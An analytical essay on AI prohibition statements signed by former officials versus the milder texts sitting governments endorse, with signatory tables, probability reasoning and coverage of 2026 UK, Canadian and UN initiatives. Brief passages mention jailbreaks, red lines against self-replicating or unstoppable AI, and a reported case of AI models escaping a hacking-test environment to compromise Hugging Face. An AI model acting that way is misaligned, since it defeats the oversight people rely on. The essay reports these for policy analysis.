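# Why former officials sign AI prohibition statements that sitting governments avoid

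## What do the statements ask governments to prohibit?

AI prohibition statements are public texts that call on governments to ban certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) development, behaviour or use. They grew out of open letters to companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI developers to pause work on more powerful models for six months. None of the major companies did so, according to the Castanet news report *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Since 2025 campaigners have turned to governments, and former presidents, ministers and security officials have signed their statements. Sitting governments have mostly declined to sign, and some have issued milder texts of their own.

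A former official is someone who once held executive, military or senior international office and holds none now. Examples are Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The sitting government is the executive now in power, meaning the head of state or government, the ministers and those who speak for them. Members of parliament belong to neither group, and those who used to be ministers count separately, as former ministers in parliament.

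The three AI texts Robinson signed between September 2025 and March 2026 differ a good deal in what a government would have to do to comply. The Statement on Superintelligence would require the most, and a declaration by The Elders, a group of retired leaders, would require the least. The Global Call for AI Red Lines falls between them, though exactly where depends on negotiations that have yet to happen.

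### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence with a short preamble, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Mullen and Robinson signed it. The statement launched on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's website now misleadingly dates its press release to March 2026.

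The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system existed when people signed, but according to the preamble, leading companies aim to build one within a decade. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, with "most" tasks in place of "essentially all". The difference would matter to anyone drafting a law, because a ban based on the looser definition would apply earlier, to systems that beat every human at most tasks while people still led in a sizeable minority. The preamble's definition is the better guide to what the signatories meant, because it appears directly above the sentence they signed.

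A conditional prohibition is a ban that governments would lift once stated conditions are met. Stuart Russell, a signatory and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in a comment for the launch, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." In his view, the signatories were only asking for proper safeguards on something that its own developers think could well wipe out humanity.

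This most likely means that the statement shifts the burden of proof to developers, who could go ahead once they had satisfied scientists and the public. That is closer to how a regulator licenses a drug than to an ordinary ban or moratorium. A ban, such as one on a nerve agent, is usually permanent, while a moratorium usually runs for a set time regardless of what people learn during it. Reporters did not make this distinction. Bloomberg and Castanet both wrote of a ban, and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, used "moratorium" in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

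Russell's reading fits about half of the text. Requiring scientists to agree that the work is safe is a safety requirement, as he describes it, but requiring public buy-in is not. If every expert agreed that a superintelligent system was safe and the public still did not want it, the prohibition would stand. The comparison with a licence also works only if developers have some prospect of getting one, and Hardin reports experts' warnings that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. A government that adopted the statement today would be forbidding the work outright, for a period nobody can estimate.

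The sentence contains no deadline, treaty or means of enforcement. It does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus, or whether a poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum would establish public consent, and in which countries. Governments do not appear in it, although only they can prohibit anything. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, did give the government a role in an interview, where he spoke of stigmatising the race to superintelligence "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in", Castanet reported.

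The brevity is partly deliberate. According to the preamble, the purpose is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that others know it. The blogger Zvi, a supporter, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that such a statement need not request any concrete short-term policy. He read it as ruling out actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and thought a reasonable version might leave AI development largely undisturbed for the next few years. The demand is heavier than that suggests, because someone would still have to decide in law which training runs come too close to superintelligence, and the companies that would have to stop are among the largest in the world.

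### An agreement whose content is still open

The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* a month earlier, on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's 80th session. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed it. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

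A red line is a specific AI behaviour or use that states agree to forbid under all circumstances. The campaign endorses no particular one. Its organisers leave the choice to later talks between scientists and diplomats, and offer ten examples in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ):

| Example | What states would forbid | Earlier text that the organisers cite beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | US–China understanding |
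| Autonomous weapons | Deploying and using lethal weapons without meaningful human control and clear accountability | None |
| Mass surveillance | Using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation, 193 states |
| Impersonation | Using or deploying systems that pass for human without disclosure | None |
| Children's safety | Using AI to make sexual abuse material or to manipulate minors | None |
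| Mass persuasion | Deploying systems that out-persuade human experts in order to manipulate large populations | None |
| Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help to develop such weapons | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation | Consensus among Chinese and US scientists |
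| Termination | Developing systems that nobody can shut down at once if control fails | Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil-society text |

As the right-hand column shows, the examples forbid a use or a deployment where the organisers can point to something states have already accepted. The two examples that would forbid development itself, on self-replication and termination, rest on texts by scientists and civil society. A government could therefore easily accept several of these lines, having in effect accepted them before, and still resist the ones that would stop a laboratory from building something.

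The examples also cannot be attributed to everyone who signed. The organisers caution that the FAQ may not capture every signatory's views, and its current version refers to events of 2026, which nobody signing in September 2025 could have read about. The demand itself still reads as the cognitive scientist Marcus quoted it on launch day in *AI red lines*. He signed while saying that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the text and took a different view of what current models do. Santos's signature is evidence that he wants an agreement on red lines, but it does not indicate which ones.

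Whether a prohibition covers a use or a behaviour determines who has to obey it. The fullest account of this difference is in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does not vouch for its views. A red line on a use binds the people who deploy or operate a system. For example, they may not use it for mass surveillance, even if it is capable of that. A red line on a behaviour binds the developer, who must build a system that never does the forbidden thing, even on a user's instruction, and must demonstrate this before release. Nuclear regulation works similarly. An operator must show that failure is extremely improbable before starting the plant, even if nobody yet knows how to design a plant that reliable.

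According to the post, the developers of present-day language models probably cannot show this. The models' inner workings are too opaque to support confident guarantees, their training leads them to imitate both good and bad human conduct, and users keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). If so, a single strict behavioural red line could keep many existing systems off the market, a greater immediate effect than the Statement on Superintelligence would have. The effect would depend on how the red line was drafted. Self-replication is fairly easy to define because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system that gathers computing resources for a harmless task might or might not qualify.

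The deadline is also less strict than the Call's wording suggests. Read literally, the Call asks for working, enforceable limits by 31 December 2026. The organisers' FAQ names two outcomes to aim for by then: a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that launches talks on a binding treaty. Either would only begin the process of setting those limits. On 23 November 2026, with little more than five weeks left, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

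Such a joint ministerial statement would be a political declaration, in which governments state intentions without creating legal obligations. One example from sitting governments is the appeal for control of frontier AI models that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The Call's organisers eventually want to go further, with a treaty, national regulators that can license and punish, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

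The Global Call ranks below the Statement on Superintelligence mainly because governments would write the red lines themselves and could keep out whatever they disliked. The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". The Statement doesn't let governments choose what to forbid. But this ranking holds best for countries with leading AI companies. A state that has none would give up very little by outlawing superintelligence, while a red line on surveillance or autonomous weapons would restrict its own police and army.

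### A call to regulate

Nelson Mandela founded The Elders in 2007, after the entrepreneur Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel brought him the idea. The group works for peace, justice, human rights and environmental protection, and in *Who we are* it claims to be independent of all outside influence. Its members hold no public office and, according to the group's founding announcement, step down if they are elected to one. Mandela said at the time that the group could "speak freely and boldly".

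Five former presidents and prime ministers, including Santos and Robinson, joined scientists including Russell in signing The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (27 March 2026). The signatories want governments to manage AI urgently, and they reject three excuses for inaction: that technology moves too fast, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They single out military use, human rights and the environmental burden of data centres. Their most specific request is for "a more inclusive global dialogue on AI governance", with an essential role for the UN.

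The declaration contains no prohibition, deadline or proposed treaty, and it does not use the word "superintelligence." "AI is here to stay," the signatories write. A government could comply by regulating somewhat more and attending more meetings. KBC's *Experts, leaders demand urgent governments action to prevent AI crisis* reports that a serving official, Kenya's special envoy on technology Philip Thigo, signed it and said publicly that he was "privileged and humbled" to do so.

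So former leaders also sign mild texts. Robinson backed the prohibition of superintelligence in October and this declaration five months later, and the two positions are compatible. The Elders also want measures that go beyond the declaration. In an earlier statement, they called unregulated AI progress an existential threat and sought a new global architecture modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Their current programme, described in The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, includes support for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which would amount to a red line if it banned them. The March declaration may be mild because such a varied group had to agree on it.

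### What a signature can mean

Collective responsibility helps explain who signs such statements and who doesn't. Under this rule, ministers in cabinet systems must publicly support government policy or resign. A minister who signs a prohibition statement that contradicts her government's policy therefore risks her job, while a legislator outside the government is freer to sign. Legislators who are not ministers can even introduce their own bills, called private member's bills, though few become law without government support.

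Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it requires no sacrifice and commits the speaker to nothing. A "costly signal" is an act that reveals conviction because someone without that conviction would not make the sacrifice it requires. The same sentence about superintelligence might be cheap talk from a retired admiral and a costly signal from a defence minister. Whether it is cheap talk from the admiral depends on the facts of his life after office.

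A selection effect is a pattern that comes from how people got onto a list, not from differences in what they believe. The Elders are a clear example because the group's rules exclude anyone in public office. Every Elder who signs a statement is therefore out of office at the time, and this would be true even if every serving president agreed with the text.

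## How strong is the divide between former and sitting officials?

At least nine former leaders and ministers, but no sitting minister or head of government, appear among the signatories displayed by the Global Call's organisers or the names publicised from the Statement on Superintelligence. This difference is weak evidence that holding office changes people's willingness to sign, because former ministers far outnumber serving ones and campaigners mostly recruited people outside government. Serving legislators have also signed in large numbers, so any divide applies to serving members of the executive rather than to all sitting officials.

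### Who signed

The table sorts the political signatories of both texts by office. The Global Call's organisers print an office beside each prominent name. The Statement is harder to sort because it has 71,390 signatures, by the Future of Life Institute's count, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Its column covers only people the institute or reporters singled out, so its numbers are minimums. Still, the organisers named Prince Harry in their launch publicity, so they are unlikely to have left out a serving prime minister who had signed.

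| Office | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Former heads of state or government | 4: Santos (Colombia), Robinson (Ireland), Sagasti (Peru), Letta (Italy) | 1: Robinson |
| Former ministers | 5: Varoufakis (Greece), Béliz (Argentina), Rodrigues (Portugal), Carrozza (Italy), Lalonde (France) | None publicised |
| Former security and international officials | 2: Üzümcü (chemical weapons inspectorate), Kőrösi (UN General Assembly) | 3: Mullen, Rice, Wolfsthal (all US) |
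| Serving legislators | 6: Ascani (Italy), Kidron and Clement-Jones (House of Lords), Benifei and Lagodinsky (European Parliament), Wiener (California) | "Several" British and European parliamentarians |
| Serving executive officials below minister | 2: Tang (Taiwan), Salau (Nigeria) | None publicised |
| Sitting ministers and heads of government | None | None publicised |

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now reports 11 former heads of state and ministers, up from the nine in its launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The offices it displays account for only nine. Counting Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would make ten, but no other displayed title suggests an eleventh.

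Tang is the hardest case to place. The organisers list Tang's current post, cyber ambassador, alongside the ministerial one. Their launch announcement counted Tang among "policymakers", separately from the nine. An ambassador speaks for a government, which puts Tang closer to serving officials than to former ones, although ambassadors usually carry out policy set by others.

While still minister of digital affairs, Tang had also signed a similar statement, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but did not ask governments to prohibit anything. They also included former leaders, such as Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia and Baburam Bhattarai of Nepal. So the subject of AI catastrophe does not by itself deter every sitting minister. The demand for a prohibition might, but one minister from one government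 is weak evidence for that.

Adetola Salau, the other serving official on the Global Call, is a special adviser to Nigeria's education minister. An adviser's signature does not commit the minister, just as Philip Thigo's signature on The Elders' declaration did not make it Kenyan policy. Paolo Benanti, a signatory of the Statement whom Hardin describes as a papal AI adviser, is a more unusual case. The pope is head of state of Vatican City, so on a very literal reading Benanti advises a sitting head of state.

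Hardin gives Jon Wolfsthal's title at the National Security Council without the word "former", which makes him look like a serving White House official, but he held the post under Barack Obama. Steve Bannon appears as a media figure, although he was White House chief strategist in 2017. Counting him would raise the number of former American officials on the Statement to four. None of these corrections puts a sitting minister on either list.

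### Legislators in office

Holding office does not seem to be enough to stop people signing, since the fourth row of the table would otherwise be nearly empty too. That row includes Anna Ascani, a vice-president of the Italian Chamber of Deputies; Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament; and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* also reported that "several British and European parliamentarians" had signed the Statement, but did not name them.

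In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers, including Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party members, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to back a bill that would ban building superintelligence in the UK and to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, relays a count by The Guardian of 15 former ministers among the signatories, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. By that count, former ministers made up at most about a fifth of the signatories.

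ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published that letter. It also ran the Canadian legislators' campaign of June 2026, whose supporters want Canada to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. The signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada include Conservative and Liberal MPs, four senators and Martin Champoux, who signed for all the Bloc Québécois MPs. Three of the Liberals, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are former ministers. Prime Minister Mark Carney, also a Liberal, signed a milder 20-country statement on AI oversight that September, as Karadeglija reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Since Carney and the three former ministers share a party and a country and signed only months apart, the obvious remaining difference is that Carney runs the government.

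Two sitting U.S. legislators have gone well beyond signing statements. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* highlighted seven former Members of Congress from both parties and mentioned no current ones. This fits the in-office, out-of-office account better. Perhaps leaving Congress freed them to sign, but the institute may simply have known more former members than current ones, or the former members may have had more time to answer. The Sanders and Casar bill came eleven months later, so whatever held current members back in October 2025 did not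 hold all of them back for long.

Backbenchers also appear to find a ban almost as easy to support as regulation. ControlAI's milder British statement, which seeks binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, had 93 supporters at Westminster by May 2026. The September letter, which asked for an outright ban, drew more than 70 signatures from the same parliament. The comparison is rough because the two groups overlap only in part and the letter came after a summer of bad news about AI.

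Naomi Long may be an exception among ministers. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK lists her as a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly. She became Northern Ireland's justice minister in February 2024, before the campaign began, and if she still held that post when she signed, she was a sitting minister in a devolved government. However, the statement contains no prohibition, and a Northern Ireland justice minister does not speak for the UK government.

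### How many ministers would have signed by chance?

A lack of signatures from sitting ministers is surprising only if we would expect some. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 40,000 living former ministers and 4,000 sitting ones. If 11 former ministers sign a statement, their signing rate is 11 in 40,000, or about one in 3,600. At the same rate, we would expect 1.1 signatures from sitting ministers.

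If holding office had no effect on anyone's willingness to sign, the list would still lack a sitting minister about a third of the time. For rare and independent events, the probability of seeing none is approximately e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number, and λ = 1.1 gives 0.33. Using the nine people identified on the Global Call's list instead of the advertised 11 raises this probability to 41 percent.

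The ratio of former to sitting ministers matters more than the absolute numbers, and it can be roughly estimated. If ministers serve for four years on average and live for another 25, there will be about six living former ministers for every sitting one in a steady state. (Both averages are again illustrative.) If both groups were equally likely to sign, eleven former signatories would predict about 1.8 sitting ones, and there would be no sitting signatories by chance about one time in six. That probability would fall below the conventional 5 percent only if former ministers outnumbered sitting ones by less than about 3.7 to one. For that to hold worldwide, ministers would need long careers or short retirements.

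The calculation also treats each signature as a separate decision, but Santos chairs The Elders and Robinson is a member, so their signatures on the Global Call may be closer to one decision than two. That makes the empty row even less informative. Adding the Statement to the sample barely helps, because Robinson is also the only former head of state publicised as a signatory to it.

The UK allows a better test because the size of its parliament is known. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that ControlAI had signed up 125 parliamentarians by 5 May 2026, or about 8.9 percent of the total. lgonza and a co-author, who wrote it, collaborate with ControlAI and declare the conflict of interest. Their percentage is probably too high. It implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of Westminster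 alone, but 32 of the 125 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The 93 at Westminster make up between 6 and 7 percent of its members.

That rate is far higher than one in 3,600, and high enough for the absence of serving ministers to be informative. The September letter was signed by 15 former ministers and no serving ones. Suppose, for illustration, that Parliament contains 300 former ministers and 120 serving ones. If both groups were equally likely to sign, the chance that all 15 ministerial signatures would come from former ministers is (300/420)^15, or about 0.6 percent, so luck is a poor explanation for the absence of serving ministers.

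But the letter was a petition from parliamentarians to the prime minister, in support of a bill that his government does not back. A serving minister who signed would have been publicly lobbying the prime minister against government policy, which collective responsibility forbids. So the result is statistically strong but little evidence of what ministers believe, because it would be the same even if every one of them privately agreed with the letter.

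### How campaigners found their signatories

The organisers of the Global Call invite people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign through a form, and they review every submission before publishing it. Nothing in this procedure excludes ministers, but a minister would be an odd signatory because the Call is an appeal to governments, including the minister's own.

The organisers asked former presidents to lend their names and sitting governments to negotiate, so the list of signatures reflects only the first request. In the first six months after the launch, they held six workshops in five countries, where researchers and campaigners met representatives of the UK, Brazil, India, Japan, Canada and others. They also report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries.

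The Statement was open to anyone with an email address, so a minister could have signed without an invitation. The Future of Life Institute filters out spam and duplicates, has its staff review each entry, and marks a signature as verified when it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration. The organisers recruited the prominent signatories themselves, and CBS News described the inclusion of Bannon and the commentator Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's movement. Tegmark told CBS that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, though he did not expect them to sign. He did not mention writing to ministers. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported that the Statement's website also displayed comments by notable people who had not signed, including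 one serving official, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar.

Some former leaders were probably also recruited by people they already knew. On 14 February 2024 The Elders, then chaired by Robinson, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging world leaders to show "long-view leadership" on the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. Twenty months later Robinson was the only former head of state the institute publicised as a signatory of the Statement. Branson, who had helped to start The Elders, signed it too. Robinson might well have signed a stranger's letter on its merits, but it is more likely that people who had already worked with her asked her to sign.

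The three lists are not independent evidence of how former leaders behave, because their signatories overlap and their organisers know one another. Robinson, Yoshua Bengio and Russell signed the Global Call, the Statement and The Elders' declaration. Santos and the journalist Maria Ressa signed the Global Call and the declaration. Russell founded the Berkeley centre that co-organised the Global Call, and Tegmark, who runs the rival text, also signed the Global Call.

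Recruitment in Britain was more systematic, and lgonza's account gives the clearest measure of the selection effect. ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff working on Westminster. The staff wrote cold to backbench MPs and peers, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign. They held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. Over roughly the same period, ControlAI had about one documented meeting with a minister, while the AI industry and its allies had at least 530.

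If ministers were as willing as backbenchers to sign after a briefing, one meeting with a 48.5 percent chance of success would still leave the campaign without a minister 51.5 percent of the time. The campaign could therefore have ended up with no serving ministers simply because it met so few. But the assumption is generous, since people who accept a meeting are more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and a minister who never answered may have been refusing.

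Whether serving legislators sign depends a great deal on whether somebody asks them. When ControlAI started, by lgonza's count, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the extinction risk from AI. A year later, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) cited more than 100 British parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's milder statement, and by July 2026 Fortune (2026) put the number above 125. In Canada, ControlAI briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. A list of signatories from late 2024 would have included almost no serving legislators, and might have suggested that they do not sign such statements. AI also advanced a great deal in those months, and some legislators would have been persuaded without a briefing. But most of the British signatures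 followed personal contact, and only five to ten came from the emails that ControlAI's subscribers sent to their representatives.

The British prohibition campaign draws on the same pool. Apart from the bill's sponsor, Stan names five signatories of the letter to Burnham: Butler, John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Floella Benjamin. All but Benjamin are also on ControlAI's list of supporters of the milder text. ControlAI produced the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The presence of 15 former ministers on the letter therefore largely reflects ControlAI's reach within Parliament and is weak evidence about former ministers in general.

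Selection alone could explain why no sitting ministers signed the Global Call or the Statement. Only one or two would have been expected to sign, two of the Global Call's four former heads of state belong to a group that excludes anyone in office, and the organisers had little reason to seek a minister's signature on an appeal to ministers. Campaigners may also have decided whom to approach based on an expectation that ministers would refuse. In that case, the selection effect partly results from whatever deters officials from signing while in office, and the two explanations cannot be fully separated.

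Explicit refusals are better evidence because they come from governments that have faced the question, so they can't be explained by how signatories were recruited. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office and gave it a draft bill, and more than 70 parliamentarians then asked Burnham by name to support a ban. His government declined. The four guardrails he later proposed to keep humans in control of AI, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, do not include a prohibition on superintelligence. In Washington, Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, dismissed fears of catastrophe from AI shortly before the Statement appeared, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

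## What have sitting governments signed and said instead?

No national government appears to have endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence by the start of December 2026. Sitting leaders had signed several texts on advanced AI that autumn, and some of these texts described the danger in much the same terms as the former officials. The main difference is that the Statement on Superintelligence would bar developers from going ahead if they cannot show that a system is safe, while the governments' texts provide for experts to test the system, companies to report what went wrong and, in some circumstances, states to meet.

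### The Call for Control

The most prominent of these texts is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a political declaration about the most capable current AI models. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Støre relied on personal contacts, much as the campaigners had with former presidents. He recalled that Carney replied within ten minutes to say Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report.

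The launch list has 22 names but 20 countries, because Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, and the other countries through a president or head of government.

Press counts vary. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same count as the list, but wrongly describes Singapore as the only Asian country on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission a day later, and Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote of 22 countries in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. They probably counted names, but the text stayed open for endorsement, so another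 country may have joined overnight.

The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not on the list, so it lacked the home countries of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Canada and Germany were the only G7 members on it. Reporter.gr describes the governments pushing hardest for global safeguards as mostly consumers of AI. These governments did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, even though most of them would give up little under one.

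The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

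Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines have the same model in mind. They want any agreement to combine "a clear list of prohibitions", auditable verification and an independent oversight body, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The leaders proposed to explore verification and an international body, but left out the list of prohibitions. That is a large omission if the nuclear agency is the model, because its inspectors check whether states are keeping a treaty promise not to turn nuclear material into weapons. Without a list, an AI agency could report that a company had fallen short of a standard, but no state would have agreed that the company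 must then stop.

In its strongest sentence, the Call for Control states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". If that were law, a strict judge could use it to prohibit much of what a superintelligence ban would, since nobody could lawfully build a system that escapes human control. But the leaders did not say who is responsible for keeping AI under control or what should happen to a developer who fails to do so, and none of their requests would settle either question.

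The request for "mandatory" testing has a similar gap. The leaders addressed it to companies, which can adopt a rule for themselves but cannot impose it on their competitors. The Jakarta Post reported a demand for "binding safety measures", but "binding" does not appear in the text. Hindustan Times pointed out that the signatories neither defined the thresholds that would bring states together nor created a testing regime.

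Testing before deployment also comes late. The leaders cited recent cases in which AI systems bypassed safeguards and broke into real systems. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment built to test their hacking skills and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Mondaq, 2026). The harm happened during a test, so a duty to test before release would not have prevented it by itself, though better protocols and outside evaluators might have. A ban on development would apply earlier, while the company is still building the system.

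Campaigners' reactions show how far the text is from a ban. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, welcomed the proposed institution as an excellent first step. But his *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) also called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Aguirre asked every country to halt that work, require licences before both development and release, and make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. The Straits Times also observed that the leaders had not suggested a slowdown outright.

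Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, raised a different objection. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US could already use European legislation and anti-hacking laws against the companies. He expected the reckless conduct to end quickly if executives faced prison or their firms faced fines in the billions. His argument also counts against the prohibition statements, which, like a global agreement, depend on new rules that governments have yet to write. It is weaker for a system that has not yet broken any law.

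### The Paris Call

France was not on the September list, but seven weeks later Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the participants included the heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, the UK and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, and executives from seven AI companies. Taking part does not prove that any of them signed. The French presidency described the text as the first of its kind to include commitments by companies.

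The commitments are more detailed than those of September. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with special attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Governments plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers agreed to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and set up ways to interrupt their systems.

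The promise about interruption is close to the Global Call's example red line on termination, but an agreed red line would be legally binding and the Paris promise is not. The Paris text's opening paragraphs aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption" of AI, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open whether the public will want the technology at all.

Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The stated aims of the Paris commitment are to protect victims and to give companies legal certainty. Clear rules could make developers pay for harm they now escape paying for, or could cap what they pay. Brakel had warned in September against "governments building a liability shield".

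### Britain between a ban and guardrails

Britain is the closest case because Parliament had a prohibition before it. On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill that would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which, as Stan explains, lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law.

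According to Mondaq, the bill's definition of superintelligence covers an AI system able to "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The Statement's definition depends instead on whether a system outperforms people at cognitive tasks.

The two definitions could lead to different verdicts on the same system. A system that surpassed every scientist and engineer but could not get around the authorities would be superintelligent under the Statement and might be legal under the bill. A narrower system with exceptional hacking ability might be illegal under the bill, even if it could do little else. Sobel's version suits a legislature better in one respect, because protecting national security is already a government's job. But it is no easier to apply,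 since regulators would have to establish what a system could do to the state without allowing it to act against the state. The bill would therefore also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to building such a system.

The government said the bill was not the right approach, and gave the same answer to the parliamentarians who asked Burnham to back it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government backing, and noted that MPs often use private members' bills to put pressure on ministers. Parliament listed the second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Ministers had not adopted the ban by the end of November.

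The UK government had also turned down a milder proposal. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort, for example when a system threatened critical infrastructure or human life on a catastrophic scale. This "kill switch" would have left companies free to build whatever they liked until an emergency. Mondaq reports that the Cabinet Office told BBC News the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing the systems.

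That reply is somewhat persuasive against a ban in one country, because a British law would not bind a laboratory in California, though it would bind Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. The reply is much less persuasive against the parliamentarians' other request, that Burnham use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government could have supported that while opposing Sobel's bill. Darren Jones, a Labour MP who had been a minister under Keir Starmer, also wrote an open letter urging the UN to intervene against "the unsafe development of super intelligence".

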